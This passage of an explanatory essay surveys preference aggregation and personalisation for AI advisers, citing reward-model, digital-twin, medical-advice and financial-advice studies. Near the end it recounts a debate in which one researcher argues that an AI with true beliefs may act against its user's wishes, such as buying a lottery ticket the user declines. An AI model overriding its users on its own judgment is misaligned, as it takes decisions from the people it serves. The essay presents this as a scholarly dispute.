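Ana would make the same choices either way. The sum still favours P, but maximin and the product switch from P to Q. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Suppose a rule scores each response using only people's utilities for that response, and its ranking must not depend on where anyone's zero is set. If people's utilities can vary enough, and the rule meets a mild condition such as continuity, it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

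Shifting the zero of a person's utility scale changes their utilities for both responses by the same amount, so the comparison can depend only on each person's gain or loss between the two. The effect of two changes together must then equal the sum of their separate effects. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

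Several papers nevertheless train models by maximin. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rewards must be normalised first, because if one reward function gives lower numbers than the others for every response, maximin optimises that function alone. It lists papers that subtract each function's lowest reward, and others that subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. Its own method subtracts a kind of average reward over the starting model's responses, with extra weight on the ones that score highly.

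This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a normalised reward for one response also depends on the rewards for other responses. Borda scores are consistent with the theorem for the same reason. The drawback, as with the equal-range rule, is that adding a response nobody wants can change the result. Suppose P and Q are 5 and 2 points above Ana's worst response, and 1 and 3 points above Ben's. If we subtract each person's minimum, maximin picks Q. Suppose we then add a response that ties with Ana's worst and is 10 points below Ben's. P and Q rise to 11 and 13 for Ben and stay the same for Ana, so maximin now picks P, even though Ben still prefers Q.

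It seems better to choose the zero point of each person's utility scale for a stated reason. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's gain relative to a model that picks between two options at random. Adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't affect this gain. One can therefore maximise the total gain while limiting how much anyone loses, or protect whoever gains least from the system, who may not be the person who is worst off in life. Both approaches require a common unit for the gains.

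### Choice noise becomes the unit of comparison

Methods that fit a separate reward for each person and then average them get their common unit from the randomness in people's choices. Suppose v_i is person i's real utility, on a scale that we could compare between people, and they choose y over z with probability

σ((v_i(y) − v_i(z))/s_i).

Here s_i is the amount of noise in their choices. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this person's choices assumes that the noise is 1, so it finds v_i/s_i, up to a constant. The average of everyone's fitted rewards is then

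(1/n) Σ v_i(y)/s_i,

which gives each person a weight of 1/s_i. Someone who chooses more steadily counts for more, just as someone with finer thresholds counts for more under Edgeworth's rule.

Suppose Ana prefers response A by 1 real unit and answers carefully, while Ben prefers response B by 1.5 units but is tired.

| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap in favour of A | +1 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
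| Noise, s | 0.5 | 2 | |
| Chance of choosing A | 88.1% | 32.1% | 60.1% |
| Fitted gap in favour of A | +2 | −0.75 | +0.625 |

B is better on average, but the average of the fitted rewards favours A. A pooled fit also favours A, but only by 0.41, because it limits the influence of decisive raters. In the 70/30 example, if everyone's choices are equally noisy, averaging individual rewards gives the right answer but the pooled fit does not.

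Collecting more comparisons from each rater doesn't help. If we multiply both Ben's real utilities and his noise by 10, he makes every choice with the same probability as before. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the same noise for everyone, and Gölz and colleagues assume the same η, so both models already assume a way to compare utilities between people. A developer could estimate how careful raters are by giving them questions with known answers, but would then have to assume that each rater is just as careful about questions of taste.

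Normalising each person's fitted rewards to run from 0 to 1 cancels the noise term s_i, since it divides both the rewards and their range. But it also removes any real difference in how much people care. If a developer averages the rewards without normalising them, raters have a reason to appear more certain than they are. When a rater always chooses the same option over another, the fitted gap between the two has no upper limit, so that rater's influence depends on how strongly the developer penalises large rewards.

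Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two ways to remove the incentive to exaggerate. The system can hold a separate vote on each decision, or it can follow one randomly chosen person's preferences. People gain nothing by exaggerating in either case, because only the direction of each preference counts. A majority vote therefore can't protect a minority with much more at stake.

The unknown noise causes no such trouble when only one person's preferences matter, because it changes only the unit of that person's utilities.

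## Can a model learn the preferences of one particular person?

An adviser that serves only Ana needs to know her utilities, but it doesn't have to weigh them against Ben's. She won't answer thousands of questions before getting advice, so developers learn most of the model from other people's data and estimate only a few numbers for each new user. This works well on simulated people, but on real people it has so far barely beaten a model that treats everyone alike.

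### Shared features and a personal vector

A common kind of personalised reward model scores response y to prompt x for person i as

r_i(x, y) = θ_i · φ(x, y).

The score is still a weighted sum of the response's features, φ(x, y), but each person now has their own list of weights, θ_i, called the person's vector. This is similar to Harsanyi's universal formula, but more modest and practical.

Suppose there are two features, detail and speed of reading. The long answer about necklaces has features (2, 0) and the short one has (1, 2).

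| | Vector | Score of long answer | Score of short answer | Chance of choosing the long one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 0.5) | 4 | 3 | 73.1% |
| Ben | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 18.2% |

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on ordinary comparisons, each labelled with the rater who made it. A language model computes the features. Training adjusts the features and all the raters' vectors together to make the raters' choices as likely as possible, so nobody has to name the features or explain a choice.

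For a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only the vector with logistic regression, a standard and reliable method. The fitted model can then score any response, so a system can use it to pick the best of several drafts for that person.

Suppose the model's starting guess for Dev's preference vector is (1, 1), which gives him a 26.9% chance of choosing the long answer, and he chooses it. The long answer's features minus the short one's are (1, −2). Fitting moves his vector in that direction, and the move is larger when the model gave his choice a lower probability. One moderate step takes the vector to about (1.37, 0.27), which raises the predicted chance to 70%. His choice might mean that he loves detail or that he doesn't mind reading, and only comparisons with other mixes of the two features can distinguish these explanations. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues,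 2026) uses the training raters to find a starting guess from which one step like this improves predictions for new people as much as possible.

Choosing each question carefully reduces how many a person has to answer. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare possible results of a policy for allocating donor hearts. The results were described by features fixed in advance, including deaths on the waiting list and fairness. Each answer rules out the vectors that would have produced the opposite choice, and the next question is chosen to split those that remain. This took about 40 questions per person.

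So few questions are enough because utility is assumed to be a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we know only that people's utilities never fall when an outcome improves on some feature, the information needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Why the other raters have to differ

A model can learn a feature only from people whose choices depend on it. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and every rater's vector is a multiple of (2, 1). Their choices then depend only on twice the detail plus the warmth, so the model may learn only this combination, in which one unit of detail counts the same as two units of warmth. Dev likes detail and dislikes warmth, and his vector is (1, −1), so he values one unit of detail at 1 and two units of warmth at −2. A model that has learned only the combination has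 to score them equally for him, however many comparisons he makes.

Kang (2026) turns this idea into a theorem in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. If the model's features are wrong by g, person i's scores are wrong by θ_i · g. If that product is zero for every user, nobody's choices reveal the error. This cannot happen when the users' vectors θ_i span the feature space, because every error then affects somebody's choices.

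Kang proves that if users are diverse enough, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long the system runs. Regret is how far the response the model ranks highest falls short of the user's best one. Without enough diversity, according to the theorem, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Users only need to be diverse enough to reveal errors that would change somebody's best response. In a simulation with ten users and ten features, total regret leveled off within 200,000 rounds.

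But Kang also assumes that each user's best response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, so the diversity condition always holds. The condition can fail only if two versions of the model score responses almost identically for the existing users and yet recommend different ones. A fixed margin rules that out, because tiny changes in the scores can't change which response comes first. So the theorem doesn't show that a model will serve a uniform group of users badly. Diversity matters for a newcomer like Dev, but Kang's main results cover only a fixed set of users.

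Barreto and colleagues bound the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people. Part of the bound shrinks only as the number of raters grows, so with 100 raters, some of it remains even if each makes a million comparisons. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a different rater. This doesn't justify asking each person only one question, because with a suitable vector almost any feature can explain a single choice.

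The rater labels also mattered. When Barreto and colleagues learned the features from pooled data without these labels and then fitted a personal vector for each new user, the personalized models were no more accurate than a single shared model.

### Sorting people into types

A simpler approach is to sort people into a few types and train a reward model for each. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) did this in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, using 21 real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. One shared model predicted 52.1% of choices. Separate models for two groups of raters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would get 50%, so none of these models had learned much.

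Separate models also leave small groups with little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) ran an experiment on film reviews in which a majority liked positive reviews and a minority liked concise ones. With a separate reward model for each group, the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before the trained system served it roughly as well as the majority. Small minorities got better results when the features were learned from everybody and weighted differently for each group. Ana would still get the average preferences of her type, whereas a personal vector can place her anywhere between the types.

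### Inferring preferences from examples in context

Instead of fitting anything to a person's choices, a developer can put those choices into a language model's prompt and ask it to predict the next one. Barreto and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, giving each ten choices by a simulated person. Both did no better than chance, while the model with personal vectors was right about 70% of the time. These language models are now old. The simulated people also liked or disliked things such as adverbs, so knowing what real people tend to want didn't help.

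Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained models for this task. They prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, will mispredict some people even after unlimited examples. Their conclusion that choices alone can't be enough is too strong, because logistic regression on the same choices recovers the vector if people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons are varied enough. The simplified transformer fails because it averages the choices and applies a fixed linear function to the average, while choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger.

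Sun and colleagues address this by recording how long people take to choose, since people usually decide faster when they have a clear preference. They assume that evidence for each option builds up at random until it reaches a threshold. If a choice of the first option counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is then exactly proportional to the utility gap. When the gap rises from 1 to 3, the average choice only rises from 0.46 to 0.91, but the average time falls from 0.23 to 0.15, so the ratio also triples.

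They tested this on 42 real people choosing between gambles with food as prizes. For people held out of the training data, 16 examples gave 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. With only four examples, accuracy was 58.1% without response times and 60.5% with them. In a chat, response times would also depend on how long the answers take to read.

### Accuracy on real and simulated people

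The most impressive results come from simulated people. Barreto and colleagues generated 500 test users, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length. Their model adapted well to a new user after 30 comparisons. But these users were perfectly consistent, and their preferences really were weighted sums of a few features.

With real people, the gains are small or absent.

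| Data | People | Comparisons per person | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM conversations, Cai and colleagues | 1,287 | from about 3 conversations | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Reddit summaries, Cai and colleagues | 40 | 50 to 100 | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues | 200 | median of 225, including tests | about 67% | about 67% |

Cai and colleagues also report 65.3% and 69.6% for their method with a newer base model, but the shared model they compared it with didn't use that base model. Most of the other personalised methods they tested on PRISM did no better than the shared model. Their method gives each person a weight on each of two scoring functions. With one function, a person's weight could only stretch the shared scores or reverse their order, but adding the second function improved accuracy only slightly.

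*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's vector into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. Setting all the personal parts to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For 60 new people, adapting to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because the model was fitting noise. Adapting did not beat using the shared part alone with any number of comparisons up to 50. The researchers found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

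The method was tested on 60 simulated people to check that it could find personal preferences at all. A person's own vector predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a shared one. Planting two opposite preferences in the real PRISM responses raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. So the method would probably have found strong, simple differences in the real data. It could have missed weaker ones, or ones that depend on the subject, such as wanting long answers about history and short ones about cooking.

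Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the code for an earlier method, LoRe. The code stored the responses people chose as plain text and the ones they rejected as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation. It predicted about 98% of choices. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the base model.

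A model of one person may not predict that person's choices much better than a shared model does. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated their own choice 68% of the time. If every choice is equally likely to match the person's lasting preference, a 68% repeat rate implies that 80% of choices match it, so even a perfect model of that preference would predict only 80% of choices. The shared models above already predict about two-thirds.

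A model can learn one person's taste when that person supplies a lot of data on one subject. For *TIGER* (2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and a separate reward model was trained on each researcher's ratings. Each model was more accurate than models trained on anyone else's ratings at predicting which of two ideas its own researcher preferred. Most users would rate far fewer than 2,000 items for an adviser, and the human part of the test involved only two people.

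The ratings also have to come from the person whose preferences the model is meant to learn. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators rated personalised responses and agreed with one another only moderately. The predictions of reward models trained on such ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with them. Outsiders may not know what Ana would like, so this is weak evidence about how well a model could learn her preferences from Ana herself.

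### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model prompted to answer as a particular person, usually with a long record of that person's earlier answers. People don't always give the same answer when asked again later, so researchers compare the twin's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers.

Twins look good by this standard. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who built twins from interviews and surveys. The twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 86% as often as people reproduced their own. In another benchmark, twins were right 71.7% of the time on average. That is 87.7% of the human figure, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

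These percentages don't show how much the twins capture about individuals. If 70% of people agreed on the answer to each question, a model that always gave the majority answer would be right 70% of the time without any information about individuals. That is already about 86% of a human figure of 82%.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examines this problem with personality questionnaires. In many of its tests, the models' predictions had a low average error but stayed close to the population average, or to the model's default prediction of how people answer. Only a few combinations of model and personality trait showed clear signs of individual prediction, and GPT-4 gave the most convincing results.

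A better test of the twins is whether their answers vary from person to person as people's own answers do. A model that gave everyone the average answer might be accurate but would fail this test. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) measures both accuracy and this variation, using people who repeated 17 tasks in a fourth round of a study.

### People with unusual preferences

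If the shared features leave out something a person cares about, the model can't learn it from more of that person's comparisons. Suppose Chloe wants religious answers to questions about grief, and no feature records whether an answer is religious. If two answers differ only in that respect, the model gives them the same score and can't predict which one she prefers. If the religious answers she saw were also longer, the model will give long answers higher scores for her and recommend long secular ones. The model may still predict everyone else's preferences well, so its average accuracy will hardly show the problem.

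Cai and colleagues found that their model's accuracy averaged 37.9% for the worst-predicted tenth of new users on PRISM, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this is bad luck. If everyone were equally predictable, at 65%, and had 15 test comparisons, the median for PRISM in Eldagla and colleagues' study, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 43%. So the result suggests that some people are harder to predict than others, but the difference is much smaller than it looks.

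When training gave more weight to the people the model predicted badly, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth rose by only 0.7 points. Extra weight can't help much if these people are inconsistent, or if they care about something the training data doesn't show. Recruiting more varied raters and showing them more varied responses would address the second problem more directly.

### Mistakes and values can look the same

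Every accuracy figure so far measures how well a model predicts choices. An adviser also needs to know which choices reflect the person's values and which are mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't show this.

Suppose Ana always chooses the longer of two answers. At least three explanations fit.

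| What Ana values | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Picks what she values more | Chooses the long one |
| Short answers | Picks what she values less | Chooses the long one |
| Neither | Picks long answers out of habit | Chooses the long one |

The explanations agree about every choice she could make, so no amount of data on her choices will show which is true. But they imply different advice. If the second is true, giving her long answers is the worst thing an adviser could do.

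The second explanation seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't find the right explanation by choosing the simplest. Any theory of Ana has to reproduce her behaviour, and a theory in which she values nothing and just behaves that way needs hardly anything more. A realistic theory also has to describe her values and each of her biases, so it may well be more complicated. *Policy Alignment*, a blog post that summarises the result, explains that we can attribute any values to people if we assume the right kind of irrationality.

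To choose between these explanations, we need an assumption about how people make mistakes, and it has to come from somewhere other than their choices. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors are random and that nobody chooses the worse option more often than the better one. This rules out the second and third explanations, since an indifferent person would choose the long answer only half the time. But the model also treats every steady bias as a value. If Ana picks long answers because she wrongly assumes they are more accurate, the model will treat length as something she values.

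We could instead decide that some of Ana's judgements count for more than others. Suppose she chooses a long answer over a short one, then checks it, finds that half of it is wrong and says she would rather have had the short one. We would call her first choice a mistake, because we assume that people's informed judgements are closer to their values than their first impressions. It also helps to know that nearly everyone dislikes pain and that tired people make careless choices. According to *Policy Alignment*, Armstrong himself is hopeful that such background knowledge will make it possible to infer human values. These assumptions are reasonable, but a developer has to choose them, and different choices can give Ana different utility functions.

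Even when people never make mistakes, a model may be unable to tell what they believe from what they value. If Ana doesn't pack for rain in Cardiff, she may think rain unlikely or she may not mind getting wet. Her response to a bet on rain would reveal how likely she thinks rain is only if money is worth the same to her in wet weather as in dry. *Policy Alignment* notes that even a record of what someone would choose in every situation can't, in general, separate their beliefs from their utilities. It proposes that an AI system should do what the person would want it to do, judged by that person's own beliefs and utilities together. The system then doesn't need to separate the two, but it still has to decide which of the person's wishes are mistakes.

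## What does a person lose when an adviser serves a reasonable person instead?

Learning one person's preferences is hard, so a developer might instead build an adviser for a hypothetical reasonable person, who may not resemble any actual user. But many different utility functions are reasonable. One patient wants to live as long as possible because her children are young, while another would rather have a short time at home than a long time in hospital. Advice that is excellent for the first patient can be poor for the second.

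### The cost of a compromise

We can measure what a person loses by their regret, using their own utility function:

regret_i(x) = (highest u_i of any option) − u_i(x).

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same illness and can each choose surgery, a drug or no treatment. We score each treatment from 0 to 1 on length of life and on quality of life. A person's utility is w × length + (1 − w) × quality, where w is the weight they give to length. Ana's w is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1. The adviser treats both as a reasonable person whose w is 0.5.

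| Treatment | Length | Quality | Adviser, w = 0.5 | Ana, w = 0.9 | Ben, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Drug | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| No treatment | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

The adviser recommends the drug to both Ana and Ben. The drug also has the highest average utility for the two of them, so a developer who had recovered the average perfectly would give the same advice. But Ana would get a utility of 0.92 from surgery and gets 0.61 from the drug, a regret of 0.31. Ben would get 0.91 from no treatment and gets 0.69 from the drug, a regret of 0.22.

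We measure each person's regret on their own scale, so we don't have to compare Ana's with Ben's. Giving Ana surgery and Ben no treatment is better for both of them than giving both the drug, so even the Pareto principle favours it. Ana and Ben had to compromise when they travelled together, but here neither one's treatment affects the other.

If these are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, regret also has a meaning that doesn't depend on the unit. Ana would be indifferent between the drug and a lottery with a 57.5% chance of surgery and a 42.5% chance of no treatment. For her, following the adviser's recommendation is therefore as bad as accepting a 42.5% risk of getting her worst option instead of her best. For Ben, the equivalent risk is about 35%.

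The drug is the best treatment only for people whose w is between 0.375 and 0.556. Someone just outside that range loses little by taking it. At w = 0.6, for example, surgery is better by only 0.04. The adviser doesn't need to know Ana's w precisely, because any estimate above 0.556 leads it to recommend surgery.

If the adviser knows nothing about the patient, the drug is an easy compromise to defend. For patients with weights between 0.1 and 0.9, regret is at most 0.31 with the drug, but can reach 0.63 with surgery and 0.73 with no treatment. A bad guess about the patient can also be worse than no guess. Suppose the adviser guesses whether the patient is like Ana or like Ben, and recommends surgery or no treatment accordingly. On average, Ana does better than with the drug only if the adviser correctly identifies people like her more than 57.5% of the time. For Ben, the threshold is about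 65%.

### Values inside a ranking of treatments

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall argued that medical AI should adapt to each patient's values. Her main example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups for the doctor and ranked them by statistics on disease-free survival. McDougall interpreted this as ranking treatments to maximize lifespan. That is like setting w close to 1 for everybody, which would put Ben's best option at the bottom of the list.

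McDougall worried that such a system applies the same values to every patient and hides the fact that it applies any. Doctors and patients may think the computer has found the correct treatment, when it has found the best treatment for someone who wants above all to live longer. IBM could reply that the doctor and patient still discuss the list before deciding. McDougall thought this discussion came too late, because the patient's values should already have determined the ranking. She called the alternative "value-flexible" AI, and thought it could improve on ordinary practice by prompting doctors to ask patients about their goals.

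*Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, a reply to McDougall, objects that she fails to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. The distinction matters because a patient can reject advice. But a ranking contains more than evidence. A system can report that surgery scores 1.0 for length and 0.2 for quality without assuming anything about Ana's or Ben's values, but it can't rank surgery above the drug without some value for w.

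Matching the system's goal to the patient's may not be enough either. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses a patient called Alice, who prefers a longer life to a comfortable one because she hopes to see her granddaughter born. If chemotherapy is unlikely to keep her alive until the birth, she may no longer want it. A few extra months can be worth a great deal to her or very little, depending on whether they include the birth, so no fixed w describes her preferences. Her doctor needs to know why she wants a longer life and why the system recommends what it does.

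### How language models respond to patients' values

The same concerns apply to general-purpose language models, which nobody has explicitly given a weight for length of life. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) inferred such models' values from their answers to 50 medical dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable recommendations that served different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 American physicians chose the same recommendation. Twelve models answered every case ten times each. In 82% of the cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times.

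Chandak and colleagues contrast this consistency with the disagreement among the physicians, but the two aren't directly comparable, because each physician answered only once and might have been just as consistent if asked ten times. Variation in advice also helps patients only if it follows their own values. An adviser that recommended surgery to a random half of patients and no treatment to the other half would match the split between people like Ana and people like Ben. But Ana's average utility would be 0.56 and Ben's 0.60, both lower than with the drug.

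The values the researchers inferred are more worrying. For four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, respect for the patient's wishes made up 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The other eight models were within the range of individual physicians. The cases stated what the patient or their representative wanted, so a model with a low weight on those wishes more readily recommended something else. The estimates are rough because they depend on labels for which values each option promotes. When other physicians relabelled the cases, any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. The models are also no longer the latest.

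*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) was a small pilot that tested whether models change their advice when a patient states a preference. Four models were given two medical cases, each with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, the average ratings ranged from 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro to 3.5 for GPT-5.2, so patients who said nothing about their values got different advice depending on the model.

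All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, and their ratings changed by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. When Basu could say in advance which way a preference should change the advice, the models' advice moved that way between 62.5% and 100% of the time. A small change isn't always a mistake, since a treatment can remain best across a range of values. But a model falsely reassures the patient if it acknowledges a preference and then changes its advice in the wrong direction, or doesn't change it when it should. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

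### When advice follows one answer too closely

In financial advice, models more often err by depending too heavily on one statement. An investor's attitude to risk works much like w in the medical example, because it determines how much expected growth makes up for a chance of loss. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, found that older models had different default attitudes, with GPT-4o answering an investor questionnaire more boldly than Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. All three changed their answers a great deal when told to answer as a risk-averse or risk-seeking person, so the default matters most for users who don't describe themselves.

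Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. American rules require investment advice to suit the client's whole situation, including age, income, when they will need the money and how easily they must be able to withdraw it. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted the portfolios, and income carried very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, drew on a wider range of facts. Ross and Lo point out that advice like this looks personal although it ignores most of what the client said.

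People's answers about risk are also unstable. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a survey that asked 3,712 American households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. The second time, 41% chose a different answer. The researchers then gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households, changing only the answer about risk. Where a household had changed its answer, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The 2008 financial crisis probably changed some households' minds, but answers collected six months apart in a calmer period produced swings of similar size.

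If an answer is noisy, the best estimate of a person's attitude lies between the answer and what we would expect from similar people:

estimate = expected answer + λ × (actual answer − expected answer).

Bakshi and colleagues calculate that λ is about 0.33 for the American survey, so an adviser should move only a third of the way from the expected answer to the actual one. Here, an adviser giving personal advice can legitimately use the typical person as a starting guess about someone they barely know.

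But discounting people's answers harms those who mean what they say. When the researchers warned the models that the answer was unreliable, the recommended share of stocks for clients unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%. Asking again worked much better. In a scripted test where the client corrected a mistaken answer, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client instead confirmed the change, the models still adjusted their advice to match. Real clients may be less clear than scripted ones, but a second question is a minor inconvenience compared with having a fifth of a cautious person's savings put into stocks.

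### Deciding for patients who can't be asked

Sometimes nobody can ask a second question, because the patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the legal and medical arguments, describes two standards for deciding on the patient's behalf. Substituted judgement means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able to decide. Best interests means choosing what best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

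If Ben were unconscious, someone who knew his values and followed substituted judgement would refuse treatment for him. A doctor who applied the best-interests standard and gave length and quality of life equal weight would choose the drug. In practice the two standards are often closer than this, because the patient's preferences matter under both. So best interests is not quite the standard of a reasonable person, though it comes close when nobody knows what the patient wanted.

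When a patient can't make decisions, most American states direct doctors to relatives or other representatives, who are supposed to use substituted judgement, choosing what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and their representatives tried to predict the answers. The predictions were right about 68% of the time. Representatives whom the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

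Shalowitz and colleagues compared the representatives with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't want it. Apart from that chance, it uses no information about the individual. In the scenarios where they could test it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and the representatives, who had often known the patient for decades, were right 78.4% of the time.

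Equal accuracy can hide who bears the mistakes, even though it seems to support an adviser for the reasonable person. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is always wrong about anyone who does want that, whereas relatives can sometimes recognise an unusual wish.

They may not do so often, though. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and representatives considered an imagined stroke. In one scenario, representatives predicted correctly 96% of the time whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of patients wanted it, so always predicting "yes" would have been slightly more accurate. The representatives identified one of the five patients who would have refused. The representatives' own values may explain some of their errors. *A mixed methods investigation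 of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

Newer predictors use more information about the patient. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three predicted people's preferences better than their own partners did. As with digital twins, accuracy alone doesn't show how much the models had learned about individuals.

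Critics have objected that a prediction from demographic facts doesn't respect the patient even when it is correct, because it isn't based on the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on a person's own writing and other records instead. They have not yet completed and formally tested a prototype. Even a good one would be hard to check, because nobody can ask the patient whether it was right. They discuss avoiding much of this difficulty by having the model draft a statement of the person's wishes while the person is still well, and letting the person correct it.

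In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 relatives who had made decisions for a patient supported using a predictor of the patient's preferences. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

These error rates show that substituted judgement is hard to follow, but it may still be the right aim. It is also much easier to follow for Ana, who is awake and can answer questions. It would be strange to try to follow her values when she is unconscious and replace them with a reasonable person's when she can speak. However, Ana can refuse a recommendation, so generic advice does less harm than a generic decision made on her behalf.

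### The right values with different beliefs

An adviser with exactly Ana's utility function can still act against her wishes if its beliefs differ from hers. The AI researcher Abram Demski argues this in *Policy Alignment*. In his example, an AI system expects a plan to turn out very well by people's own values, but the people expect it to turn out very badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. A system that combines their values with its own beliefs will carry out the plan, while one that does what they would want it to do will not.

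We can add a disagreement of this kind to the treatment example. Suppose Ana may die during surgery, which would give her a utility of 0. She puts the chance at 50%, while the adviser puts it at 5%. Both use her weight of 0.9.

| Chance of dying in surgery | Expected utility of surgery | Utility of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, Ana's estimate | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 5%, the adviser's estimate | 0.87 | 0.61 |

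The adviser estimates that Ana loses 0.26 by choosing the drug, while Ana estimates that she loses 0.15 by choosing surgery. They value the outcomes identically but disagree about how likely each one is, so to calculate expected regret we also have to decide whose probabilities to use.

Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, replied with the example of a lottery. If an AI system knows the winning numbers, he argued, it should buy the ticket for its user, even if the user doesn't know this and would rather it didn't. Ideally it would explain first, but if it can't, the user is still better off with the ticket. Demski answered that it depends on whether the user has reason to trust the system. A user who thinks its beliefs about lotteries are reliable would approve of its buying tickets in such cases, but one who thinks they are unreliable has no reason to want it to.

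Shah agreed that it is safer in practice to build systems that do what people would want, because a system could easily learn the wrong utility function and the errors could be catastrophic. But he maintained that a system with the right values and true beliefs would be good enough, even if it couldn't justify itself. He also worried that a system allowed to change people's minds by explaining its plans would be aiming at something it can manipulate.

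Their disagreement matters most when the system acts alone. An adviser can tell Ana that it recommends surgery because it puts the risk at 5%, and that the drug would be better for her if the risk were above 34%. She can then ask the surgeon about the risk. This seems better than silently using either estimate, because Ana can correct a mistake in either one. One commenter on Demski's post suggested a similar rule for systems that act. The system would use its own beliefs but ask for clarification when its choice is too far from what the user would approve.

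### When generic advice is enough

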